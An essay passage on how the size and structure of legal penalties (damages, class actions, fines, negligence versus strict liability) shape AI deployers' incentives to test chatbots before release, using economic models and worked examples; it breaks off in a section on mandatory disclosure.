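# How the Size and Structure of Legal Penalties Shape Deployers' Investment in Safety

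## Four kinds of legal penalty and the decision to test

A company about to release a customer-service chatbot has to decide how much testing to buy. It could run a few dozen sample conversations and release the chatbot within days, or spend two months writing difficult cases, running each one several times, checking the answers and fixing what fails. The longer option costs money and delays the savings the company expects from the chatbot. It pays off partly through customers who stay because they get correct answers, and partly through legal penalties the company avoids. The size of those penalties depends on how lawmakers and courts have designed them.

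Economists and legal scholars have spent decades studying how penalties affect precaution, mostly in medicine, consumer products, pollution and privacy. The record of penalties against companies that use AI is much shorter, so predictions of how these companies will respond have to rest partly on evidence from those older fields.

### What testing costs and yields

A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system into use with customers, workers or the public, whether or not it built the system. The EU's AI Act defines the term in nearly the same way, as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority" outside personal, non-professional activity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", builds or trains the model or system. An airline that rents a chatbot from a software company is only a deployer, while a bank that builds and uses its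 own chatbot is both. Pre-deployment testing means the checks a company makes before release to find out how often and how badly a system fails, and the fixes that follow.

Running the checks is cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of running public tests on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. On a set of 50 airline customer-service tasks, the median was $22 a run, or $0.44 a task, with a range from one cent to $3.61 depending on the model and the software around it. Those figures cover only the fees for using the model. People still have to write the cases, decide what the right answers are and fix the failures, which is probably where most of the money goes. The simulated bank support desk in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) needed 698 documents and 97 tasks, and two reviewers who had not written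 the tasks checked every one. A deployer that wants to test its chatbot against its own refund policy has to pay for similar work.

In return it learns how often the system fails, which a good demonstration can hide. The best model that Shi and colleagues tried completed 25.5% of the bank tasks on a single attempt. When they required success on four attempts in a row, the best result fell to 13.4%. Models have improved since. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' own run of the test, the leading model scored 51.3% at the start of December 2026.

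Testing can also show where to put human reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a reliability target for a system of AI and people together, looks for the cheapest rule for sending cases to a human, and then checks that rule on cases held back for the purpose. In its example, an audit of patient records, two models had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a 76% target one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that difference is 960 extra reviews, which a deployer could not have predicted from the accuracy scores alone.

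Many deployers do without this knowledge. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams evaluated their agents without a set of test cases and expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring after release, and A/B tests, which compare versions of a system on its users. These methods find errors, but often only after a customer has encountered them.

### The four penalties

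Actual damages are money for a loss that the claimant proves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on that answer and bought tickets, but the airline's webpage ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 that Moffatt had paid and the C$979.48 that the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

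The sum compensates the passenger exactly, but it gives Air Canada very little reason to test, since it would pay for perhaps a day or two of a tester's time. Air Canada's potential loss depended on how many other passengers had read the same answer, and on how many of them would take an airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

Statutory damages are a sum fixed by law for each violation or each person, and the deployer owes them without proof of loss. Under California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, for example, a customer whose chat an outside company secretly intercepts can claim $5,000 without having lost any money, or three times the actual loss if that is more. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining statutory damages*, divides every such provision into a violation, a unit to count and a sum for each unit. The unit may be a phone call, a day of interception or an affected person, and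 much of the litigation is about which unit applies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators, gives an argument for not requiring proof of loss: harms such as identity theft often come long after the violation, so a claimant who had to prove them would rarely recover anything.

Liability under the Californian law does not depend on whether the chatbot's answers are right. According to *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand*, by the lawyers Loring, Ramsden and Lee (2026), the plaintiff in a typical suit complains that a vendor's software processes the conversation without the customer's consent. Some judges allow such a suit if the vendor is merely able to use the conversations for its own purposes, such as training models. A chatbot might therefore answer a thousand test questions perfectly and still lead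 to $5,000 claims. The useful precaution is to check the vendor's data practices and the consent screen, which is a separate expense from accuracy testing. California has since narrowed the Act. GovBuddy's *SB 690* lists the bill as signed, and PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690 cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* reports that private claims for wiretapping and recording remain, at the same $5,000.

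A class action is one lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many people together. The class can ask for actual or statutory damages. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a case that Eliza Taylor brought after phoning a Domino's restaurant, on behalf of callers whose pizza orders an AI phone assistant recorded. A federal court in California refused to dismiss it in August 2025.

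Joining the claims matters because few people sue alone over a small sum. If 10,000 passengers had each lost what Moffatt lost, a class claiming actual damages would ask for about C$6.5 million. With fixed sums, the total grows much faster. Rijo reports that a jury found that Meta had unlawfully received health data from the app Flo, and that the plaintiffs then asked for about $1.1 billion, or $5,000 for each of roughly 222,000 class members. Meta is contesting the request.

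The penalty does not always fall on the deployer, however. Taylor sued ConverseNow, the vendor of the phone assistant. In a similar case over Verizon's customer-service calls, the plaintiff sued Google, which supplied the AI, but not Verizon, according to LexisNexis' *Google AI Accused Of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls*. Unless the vendor passes the cost on through its prices or contracts, the deployer, which chose the release date, bears little of it.

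A regulator imposes a regulatory fine, or a court does so at a public authority's request, and the money goes to the state. For example, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a retailer whose chatbot misleads shoppers about their right to a refund. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the CMA can impose the fine without going to court first.

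A regulator can fine a company before any loss occurs. The CMA's first fine under its new direct consumer enforcement powers, £473,000, was for failing to respond to a demand for information, according to Mondaq's *CMA issues first fine under new direct consumer enforcement powers*. Italy's data protection authority penalised the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI for weak safeguards against use by minors, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Penalizes Character.AI Owner Over Child Safety and Privacy Controls* (2026). In principle, a legislature could make failure to test punishable by a fine in the same way. Some fines also resemble statutory damages because the law sets them per violation. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that only the state's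 attorney general can enforce it.

### Carelessness, strict liability and punishment

Whether a deployer owes damages may also depend on how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, explains that in a simple model both rules produce the same level of care, so long as damages equal the harm and courts set the standard of care correctly. But courts need more information under negligence, because they have to work out how much care was right and how much the defendant took. If a court cannot observe some precaution, it cannot make that precaution part of the standard, and a company gains nothing in court by paying for it. The quality of testing may well be such a precaution, because a judge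 can easily see that a company ran a test but will find it much harder to tell whether the test was hard enough to find anything.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) makes a related argument about AI companies in general. Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether a company followed well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Strict liability, Weil argues, gives companies a reason to look for any precautions worth their cost, including testing before release. The paper is advocacy by someone who helped design a liability bill in Rhode Island, and it relies on reasoning rather than data about what companies have done.

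The chatbot cases so far blur the line between the two rules. *Moffatt* was a negligence case, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. Yet its reasons contain nothing about how the airline had tested the chatbot, and the wrong answer alone was very nearly enough to make the airline liable. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses the case alongside a German one, in which an appeal court in Hamm held two doctors responsible for a chatbot that falsely called them specialists. That court ordered an end to the false claims and allowed a further appeal. The law firm sees signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, though it concedes that neither case involved a major incident or a high-level court. If that is right, testing helps a deployer only by preventing wrong answers, and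 evidence of thorough testing will not excuse a wrong answer that reaches a customer.

Punitive damages are added to actual damages to punish and deter serious misconduct. Some statutes allow them alongside a fixed minimum. Rijo lists a US statute under which a company that discloses which videos a customer requested owes at least $2,500 and may also owe punitive damages. Other statutes set a higher fixed sum for more blameworthy violations. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, sets $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under rules like these, what a company knew matters, so a test report describing a fault that nobody repaired could count against the company.

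### The penalties compared

| Penalty | Who starts the case | What triggers payment | How the sum is set | What it grows with | Does insurance usually cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual damages | The person harmed | Proven loss; under negligence, also a lack of reasonable care | The court measures the loss | Harm | Usually, up to the policy's limit |
| Statutory damages | The person whose legal right the deployer violated | The violation itself | The legislature fixes a sum or a range | Number of violations or people | Sometimes; many policies exclude claims under privacy statutes |
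| Class action | One or a few people, on behalf of the rest | Same as for the underlying claims | The court adds up individual sums, or the parties settle | Number of people; also harm, if the class claims actual damages | Same as for the underlying claims, but a large class can exceed the limit |
| Regulatory fine | A regulator or other public authority | Breach of a rule, with or without harm | The authority or a court chooses, below a legal maximum | Often turnover or number of violations; sometimes harm | Usually not; many legal systems restrict it |

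The insurance column is the most approximate, because policies and national rules differ. Insurance still matters because a deployer whose insurer will pay the penalty has less reason to test, unless the insurer charges careless customers more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company's chatbot will talk to 100,000 customers and give 1% of them a wrong answer that costs each $50, for a total harm of $50,000. For $20,000 the company can buy testing that would halve the errors. If one in fifty harmed customers makes a claim, the company expects to pay $1,000 in actual damages, and testing would save it only $500. If a class action were certain to recover every loss, testing would save $25,000 and would be worth buying. Now suppose that the vendor also intercepts all the conversations in breach of the Californian law, and that the customers sue the company. Their claims could reach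 $500 million, but better answers would not reduce them, so they give the company no reason to improve the chatbot's answers. A fine for releasing a chatbot with no test on file would give the company a reason to run a test, but not a good one, because even a poor test would avoid the fine. Whether testing is worth buying therefore depends on what triggers a penalty as well as on its amount and probability.

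## Economic models of how much care a penalty buys

Economists describe a company's spending on safety with a model that contains only two costs. In Shavell's version, a firm spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x). More care makes the accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the best level of care, which Shavell writes as x*, is the one that makes

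x + p(x)h

as small as possible. Below x*, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and above x* it prevents less.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's chatbot will serve 100,000 customers and that, if the company doesn't test it, its wrong answers will cost 2% of them $500 each. The expected harm is $1 million. A $300,000 programme of testing and repairs would cut the share to 0.5% and the harm to $250,000. The programme and the remaining harm would together cost $550,000, leaving society $450,000 better off. Another $100,000 of testing might bring the share down to 0.4%, but that would prevent only $50,000 of harm, so the company should stop at $300,000.

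A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would make the same choice, because it would bear all of society's costs itself. This rule is strict liability with damages equal to the harm, and most of the rest of the theory is about what happens when one of those conditions doesn't hold.

### The chance of not having to pay

Many victims never claim compensation, so a company may not have to pay for a loss it caused. If q is the probability that it has to pay, the company minimises x + q·p(x)h instead of x + p(x)h. If 2% of victims recover their losses, the company expects to pay $20,000 in damages without testing and $5,000 with it. Testing therefore saves the company only $15,000, although it prevents $750,000 of expected harm. The company would gain from the $300,000 testing programme only if more than 40% of victims recovered their losses.

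Shavell gives an example of how the cost of suing can keep q low. A victim who has lost $100 will not spend $200 on a lawsuit. Yet if victims did sue, the injurer would spend $1 on care that cuts the probability of an accident from 100% to 1%, and the total cost to society, including lawsuits, would fall from $100 to $4. The victim ignores this benefit because he decides whether to sue only after the loss. Victims may also find it profitable to sue when the threat of a lawsuit does not change how injurers behave, so the legal costs produce no extra safety. Shavell suspects that much litigation over car accidents is like this, since drivers already have reason to avoid injuring themselves.

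Higher damages can make up for the missing claims. If a court awards d instead of h, the company expects to pay q·p(x)d, and this equals the full expected harm when

d = h/q.

If only 2% of victims claim successfully (q = 2%), each of them should get $25,000 for a $500 loss. Without testing there would be 2,000 victims, and the 40 who claimed successfully would collect $1 million in total, which equals the harm to all 2,000.

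Following this reasoning, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual legal test looks instead for serious misconduct. In Shavell's example, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay more than the harm it causes, while a firm that causes harm in a noticeable way should not. By the same logic, a chatbot's wrong answers would call for extra damages if customers rarely noticed them, even if nobody at the company had behaved badly.

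The multiplier need not be exact when the company has only a few options. In the example, any award above $10,000 per claimant makes the $300,000 programme worth buying. Above $50,000, the company would also buy the extra $100,000 of testing, which costs more than the harm it prevents. A court that guessed q at 1.5% or 4% would still get the right result, but one that guessed 0.5% would set damages at $100,000 and lead the company to test too much. The formula also depends on the company having the money to pay.

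### Negligence and the jump in liability

Under strict liability, the amount a company expects to pay falls gradually as it takes more care. Under negligence, that amount drops to zero once the company reaches the level of care the court requires. Suppose the court requires the $300,000 programme and every victim can recover if the company falls short. A company that spent $299,000 on a slightly weaker programme would still owe about $250,000, but would owe nothing if it spent another $1,000 to meet the standard.

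This jump makes negligence a stronger incentive than strict liability for a company close to the required level. Under negligence, testing saves the company its share of the full $1 million, because it owes nothing for the errors that remain. The programme is therefore worth buying once q exceeds 30%, compared with 40% under strict liability. Shavell concludes that, in general, damages can be somewhat lower than the harm and still produce the right level of care. They can also be higher without causing too much care, as long as courts make no mistakes, because a company that has met the standard gains nothing by taking more care.

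The size of the jump depends on which losses the court counts. Some of the wrong answers would have reached customers even after good testing, and a court could in principle award only the losses that testing would have prevented. The company would then save only its share of $750,000, as under strict liability. Shavell notes that courts often lack the information for this calculation. The customer and the company can rarely show whether a better test would have caught a particular wrong answer.

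A standard can also be so demanding that a company ignores it. If the court required a $600,000 programme and the company knew this in advance, it would do better to ignore the standard, spend $300,000 and pay the remaining $250,000 in damages, a total of $550,000. In this example the company will follow a standard that costs up to that amount.

Even when a negligence rule leads a company to test its chatbot enough, the company may release a chatbot that costs society more than it saves. Once the company has met the standard, its customers bear the remaining losses, and the company ignores those losses when it decides whether to use the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot saves $400,000 in staff costs, but testing and the remaining harm cost society $550,000. The company should not release it. Under negligence, however, the company pays only for the testing, so it makes $100,000 and releases the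 chatbot. Strict liability with full recovery would prevent the release. Shavell calls this the problem of activity levels, and it grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care. It could matter a good deal for AI systems that still make frequent mistakes after thorough testing.

### When the company cannot predict the standard

So far the court has known how much testing is right, and the company has known what the court will decide. Neither is likely for AI, where few courts have ruled on what a reasonable test looks like. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, worked out how a company responds when it can only guess. Their model measures carelessness, but it is easier to follow in terms of care. Let F(x) be the probability that a court finds the company liable after it has taken care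 x. The company minimises

x + F(x)p(x)h.

An extra dollar of care benefits the company in two ways. It reduces the harm the company must pay for if it is held liable, and it makes the company less likely to be held liable. The first benefit alone would lead to too little care, because the company would gain from reducing harm only in the cases it loses. The same problem arises when few victims sue. The second benefit encourages more care and can lead to too much.

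The balance between them is simple to state at x*, where an extra dollar of care prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. The company will want to take less care than x* if

1 − F(x*) > |F′(x*)| · p(x*)h,

where |F′(x*)| is the fall in the probability of liability that an extra dollar of care brings. In words, the company cuts back if its chance of escaping liability is larger than the amount it saves by looking slightly more careful. If the inequality is reversed, it spends too much.

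Both results can occur with the same chatbot. Suppose a court would certainly find the company negligent if it did no testing, but would do so with 60% probability after the standard $300,000 programme and 10% probability after a $400,000 programme. Including expected damages, the standard programme would cost the company $450,000 and the larger one $420,000, so the company would choose the larger one even though the extra testing costs more than the harm it prevents. Now suppose that judges can hardly tell good testing from bad, so that the probabilities are 30% without testing, 25% after the standard programme and 20% after the larger one. The company would then skip testing, because its expected damages would be $300,000, while the standard programme would cost $362,500 in all.

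Deployers are therefore more likely to test poorly when courts cannot judge the quality of testing. When courts respond strongly to visible effort, deployers may do too much of whatever courts can see, such as producing long test reports and certificates, which might or might not go with fewer wrong answers. We cannot tell from the model which problem is more common, because that depends on how judges decide. Calfee and Craswell treat the size of any correction as an empirical question.

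More uncertainty about the law or the facts can also reduce a company's profits when worse violations are more likely to lead to enforcement, according to a model summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017). Companies in that position have a reason to ask for clearer rules, even if those rules are no more lenient.

These results weaken the case for dividing harm by the probability of paying. Calfee and Craswell find that the usual multiplier is right if damages cover only the harm beyond what the standard permits. If a careless company pays for all the harm, the multiplier should be smaller, and sometimes below one, because the wish to escape liability already encourages care. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) reaches a similar conclusion about multipliers based on the average probability of punishment rather than each defendant's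 own. With these multipliers, the ideal penalty is no higher than the usual formula implies and may be lower. If the law sets one constant fine for everybody, the ideal amount may be higher or lower than the formula implies.

### The trigger

A constant fine does not fall when the company reduces harm, so it can encourage testing only if testing makes the company less likely to pay. It therefore needs its own formula. Calfee and Craswell show that the right fine is the extra harm from taking slightly less care, divided by the resulting increase in the probability of punishment rather than by the overall probability.

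Suppose a regulator would fine the chatbot company with 10% probability if it had not tested and 4% if it had. The testing programme prevents $750,000 of harm and lowers the probability of a fine by six percentage points, so a fine of $12.5 million would make the company take the whole harm into account. Any fine above $5 million would make the programme worth its price to the company. If the probability were 10% whether or not the company tested, no fine, however large, would make the programme worth its price.

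Whether testing changes that probability depends on what triggers the penalty. The table applies five penalties to one company with an annual turnover of $200 million.

| Penalty | Trigger | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with the $300,000 programme | What testing saves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual damages; 2% of victims recover | A customer's loss | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
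| Class action; 60% chance that all victims recover | A customer's loss | $600,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| $1,000 per customer; 10% chance of enforcement | A missing notice | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Fine of $1,500; 10% chance of enforcement | No test on file | $150 | Nothing | $150 |
| Fine of 3% of turnover; 10% chance of enforcement | No test on file | $600,000 | Nothing | $600,000 |

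The missing notice carries by far the largest expected penalty, but it gives the company no reason to test, and neither do the Californian claims over intercepted chats. The company can avoid the $10 million by posting the notice, probably for a few hundred dollars.

Of the two fines for not testing, the $1,500 one is far too small to justify a $300,000 testing programme, even if the regulator caught every offender. The fine based on turnover is large enough, as any fine above $3 million would be at a 10% probability of enforcement. But a company could avoid the fine just as well with a $5,000 test. To make the better test worth its cost, the regulator would have to check something that a poor test cannot produce, such as a low error rate on cases the company has not seen.

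The class action avoids this problem because each wrong answer that testing prevents saves the company an expected $300, whether the improvement came from more test cases, better instructions or a human reviewer. The company can choose the cheapest method, and the court does not need to understand it. But the incentive depends on the 60% probability. If it fell below 40%, the company would stop testing.

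### Whether liability is needed at all

The table leaves out the customers a company may lose when its chatbot makes mistakes. Shavell's survey shows that how much care firms take to keep customers depends heavily on what those customers know. If they can observe how risky each firm's product is, they will pay more for a safer one, and firms take the right amount of care without any liability. If they know only the average risk in the market, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one, so no firm spends anything on care unless the law makes it. If customers also misjudge the average, strict liability has the further advantage of including the risk in the price, where they can see it.

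In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that markets and regulation often make products safe enough without liability. They compared the costs of liability with three benefits: safer products, prices that reflect risk, and compensation for victims. They noted that bad publicity already threatens the sales of a dangerous product and that many products have to meet safety regulations, so liability's safety benefit is only what it adds to these. They found no measurable addition for the few widely sold products that researchers had studied. Insurance already compensates many victims, and for each dollar that reaches a victim through liability, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that the case for liability is weak where markets and regulation are strong, above all for widely sold products such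 as cars and drugs, but they did not call for immediate changes in the law.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that evidence about a few products was too thin to show that liability adds nothing to safety. They also objected to treating liability only as a tool for deterrence and compensation, since it also lets injured people hold a company accountable for wronging them. Polinsky and Shavell had deliberately left fairness out of their calculation, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. The narrower question of how much testing a penalty induces depends mainly on how well markets and regulators work in a particular industry.

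Market forces may not make the deployers of many AI systems careful enough. A traveller choosing an airline cannot compare chatbot error rates, and a customer who is wrongly told that no refund is available may never find out. This resembles Shavell's case in which a careful firm cannot charge more for its care. Some people affected by AI systems, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software, are not the deployer's customers. Polinsky and Shavell themselves consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm, because strangers cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. Their argument for relying on market forces is stronger for popular products whose failures are easy to see and quickly reach the news, which may include the best-known chatbots.

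### Developers and deployers

A deployer often rents its model from a developer, and both can make the system safer. In the general theory, dividing strict liability between two firms that act independently weakens each firm's incentive. If each pays half the damages, preventing a dollar of harm saves each only fifty cents. Shavell adds that the problem disappears if the firms act in concert, since together they bear the whole loss. Two recent models of AI supply chains reach different conclusions about whether developers and deployers can coordinate this way through their contracts.

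Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, chooses its own additional investment, and competes for customers. Safety investment in the model means collecting data for safety training, which is closer to fixing a system after a test than to testing it. More data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns.

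The model gives a formula for how deployers respond to larger penalties. If the provider's contribution is small, the total amount of safety data behind each firm's system is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where b measures how much accidents cost the firm, λ is the price of data, A is the effect of the firm's costs on its profits, and β describes how quickly accidents decline as data are added. Higher fines for accidents raise b. With β equal to 1, fines that quadrupled b would only double the investment. If the provider invests more, the firms invest less, though the total does not fall. With enough firms to share the benefit, the provider may do so much that they add nothing of their own.

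Tsoy finds that competition generally makes deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not fully reflect the benefit of its investment to all the firms. A legal minimum level of safety never lowers investment in this model, but a very strict one can reduce profits so much that firms give up the technology or the provider leaves the market. Moving part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profits, because the provider raises its fees to cover the new risk.

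The results on regulation assume perfect enforcement. The regulator can design an audit that measures safety properly and back it with large enough fines, so a company cannot comply by passing a poor test or hope to go unnoticed. The model therefore shows how companies might respond to an effective standard, but not whether a fine for having no test on file would work. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on smaller errors, so the model fits a customer-service chatbot better than a system that could cause a disaster.

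The division of liability matters much more in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a patient. An AI system recommends one of them, but sometimes its recommendation is based on false information. The expert can pay to check the recommendation and will catch some of these errors. The developer can pay to make such errors rarer, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent. The paper calls the expert the AI's operator, which is roughly a deployer.

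If the operator is liable, it checks the AI and chooses between the options exactly as society would want, because it bears the harm from its own decisions. But the developer invests nothing, because it bears no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that its customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator makes worse decisions. An operator that can pass the blame to the developer may follow the AI without checking it. It may also become too cautious. For example, a doctor who worries about reputation and does not expect to check the AI may decide not to use it at all.

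The two companies' efforts can also undermine each other. In the paper's numerical example, the risky option causes 20 units of harm 30% of the time, and a check catches 80% of the AI's errors. For a liable developer, one percentage point of extra accuracy saves 0.03 units of expected damages if the operator does not check, but only 0.006 if it does. Better human checking can therefore lead the developer to build a less accurate system, and De Chiara and colleagues show that the reduction is sometimes larger than it should be.

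De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only when it leads operators to check and the checking is worth its cost, which happens at intermediate levels of accuracy. Once the technology is good enough, checking is no longer worth its cost, and developer liability is always better because it alone encourages further improvement. The right rule may therefore change as AI improves. They also consider a rule that makes the operator liable unless it has checked the output. This rule produces more checking, but some of it is done only to shift the blame, and the rule requires proof in court that the check took place. They assume throughout that both companies can pay for the harm in full, and say the best allocation of liability would change if either could not.

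De Chiara and colleagues disagree with Tsoy mainly because their models differ in what the deployer can see. Tsoy's firms know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, so the fee can reflect it. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the investment is hidden. When they make accuracy public instead, operator liability leads both companies to make the right choices. Public benchmark scores show some of an AI model's accuracy, but not how well it will handle a particular airline's refund policy. A deployer could find that out by testing several AI models on its own cases before choosing one, which would give developers a reason to compete on the results.

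## Economic models of testing and the reward for not knowing

Most precautions prevent harm directly. A guard on a machine keeps hands away from the blades whether or not anyone has measured the danger. Testing a chatbot prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, by repairing the chatbot, adding a human reviewer or cancelling the release. The result also stays in the company's files, where a claimant's lawyers may find it. The standard model of care leaves out both features of testing, and a company that considers them may prefer not to know how well its system works.

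### What a test is worth

In an invented example, a new chatbot has a 10% chance of a serious fault in its answers about refunds. The fault would cost customers $1 million, so the expected harm is $100,000. A repair costs $100,000 and cuts the harm from a faulty chatbot to $400,000. Repairing without testing brings the expected cost of repairs and remaining harm to $140,000, which is worse than leaving the chatbot alone. A company that tests first repairs only if it finds the fault, which lowers that expected cost to $50,000. Society should therefore be willing to pay up to $50,000 for the test.

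*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines when a company would value information about risk as much as society does. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's finding that strict liability gives the right incentive because the company pays for all the harm it causes. Under negligence, the incentive depends on how the court defines carelessness. The table applies this to the chatbot, assuming that every victim recovers damages and the company can pay them.

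| Rule | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost after a test, not counting its price | Most the company would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Negligence: careless if it left a fault unrepaired, known or not | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Negligence: careless only if it left a known fault unrepaired | Nothing | $10,000 | Nothing |
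| Negligence: careless if it left a known fault unrepaired or skipped a worthwhile test | $100,000 if the test costs less than $50,000; otherwise nothing | $10,000 | $50,000 |

In the second row, the company overvalues the test because it does not pay for the remaining $400,000 of harm once it has made the repair. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute this argument to Louis Kaplow and Shavell. In the third row, ignorance is a complete defence. The last rule restores the right incentive, but the court has to judge whether a test was worth its price given only what was known beforehand.

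The value of a test to the company also depends on how many victims recover damages. Repairing a faulty chatbot costs $100,000 and prevents $600,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the company will make the repair only if it would otherwise pay damages for at least a sixth of that harm. If just 2% of victims recover damages, the company would leave the fault alone even if it knew about it. The test is then worthless to the company, because no result would change what it does.

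Insurance can further reduce the value of information. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study injurers who dislike risk and can buy full cover at a fair price. An injurer who stays ignorant pays an average premium, while one who investigates may discover that its activity is dangerous and have to pay more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, under both strict liability and negligence, this premium risk can outweigh the benefit of taking better precautions, in which case the injurer would turn down even free information. This probably matters more for a small deployer than for a large one, which can absorb a higher premium.

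### The test result as evidence

Test results can also help claimants in court. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), lawyers at BakerHostetler, describe a hypothetical lawsuit over harmful AI advice. During discovery, when the two sides exchange documents, the claimants obtain testing data and records of internal debates about the design. At trial, they tell the jury that the company put speed ahead of safety even though it knew people would trust the system.

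Testing is most dangerous to a company when claimants could not have produced the evidence themselves. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts had created this situation for chemicals. A cancer patient who blamed a product had to present scientific research linking it to the disease. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research, but if it did none, claimants and government programmes were unlikely to do it either, and the manufacturer could generally avoid liability. If it did the research and found a long-term danger, it gave claimants the proof they needed. Even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it from lawsuits.

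Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals then in commerce. This figure is consistent with the argument that liability law discourages testing, but it does not show how much of the gap liability law caused. Wagner also blames markets and regulators, and notes that nobody seemed to have studied how liability rules affect testing for delayed harms.

Nobody could realistically have obtained some of the missing knowledge. Wagner quotes an estimate that it would take three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Other gaps existed only because nobody had paid for basic tests. Courts made claimants bear the burden of both kinds of ignorance, whereas Wagner would make manufacturers responsible for the basic testing.

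The argument applies to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. Wagner accepts that it may not hold when an injury is immediate or traceable to a single product. A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's answer about refunds can show where the answer came from by saving the conversation, without any research. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software is closer to the cancer patient. To show that the software treats a group unfairly, the applicant would need results for many other applicants, which the employer holds. If the employer has never made the comparison, the applicant has to obtain the raw data and pay an expert to analyse it.

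A company may also test to keep a harm hidden. *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* (Lee, 2026) models a harm that nobody can discover until some customers have suffered it. Under strict liability with ordinary compensation, the seller has a reason to test too much in secret. If it finds the harm first, it can withdraw the product or try to fix it, which makes the public less likely to notice what happened to the early customers. But the seller also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

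Shavell's result favouring strict liability therefore holds only if the harm comes to light. In Lee's model, strict liability produces the best outcome only with punitive damages adjusted to the circumstances. Immunity for the unknowable harm would be a simpler way to remove the distortion, though early victims would bear their own losses. A deployer can change a chatbot overnight without telling anyone, so secret correction may be easier with software than with a drug or a car. However, Lee's case for immunity does not apply to ordinary errors that a company could have found before release.

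### When companies must publish what they find

Making companies disclose their results is one answer to secrecy, but it can backfire. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows this with a model in which each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn exactly how harmful it is. Customers cannot tell whether a silent firm has a bad result or never looked, so they become somewhat suspicious of silence but do not assume the worst.

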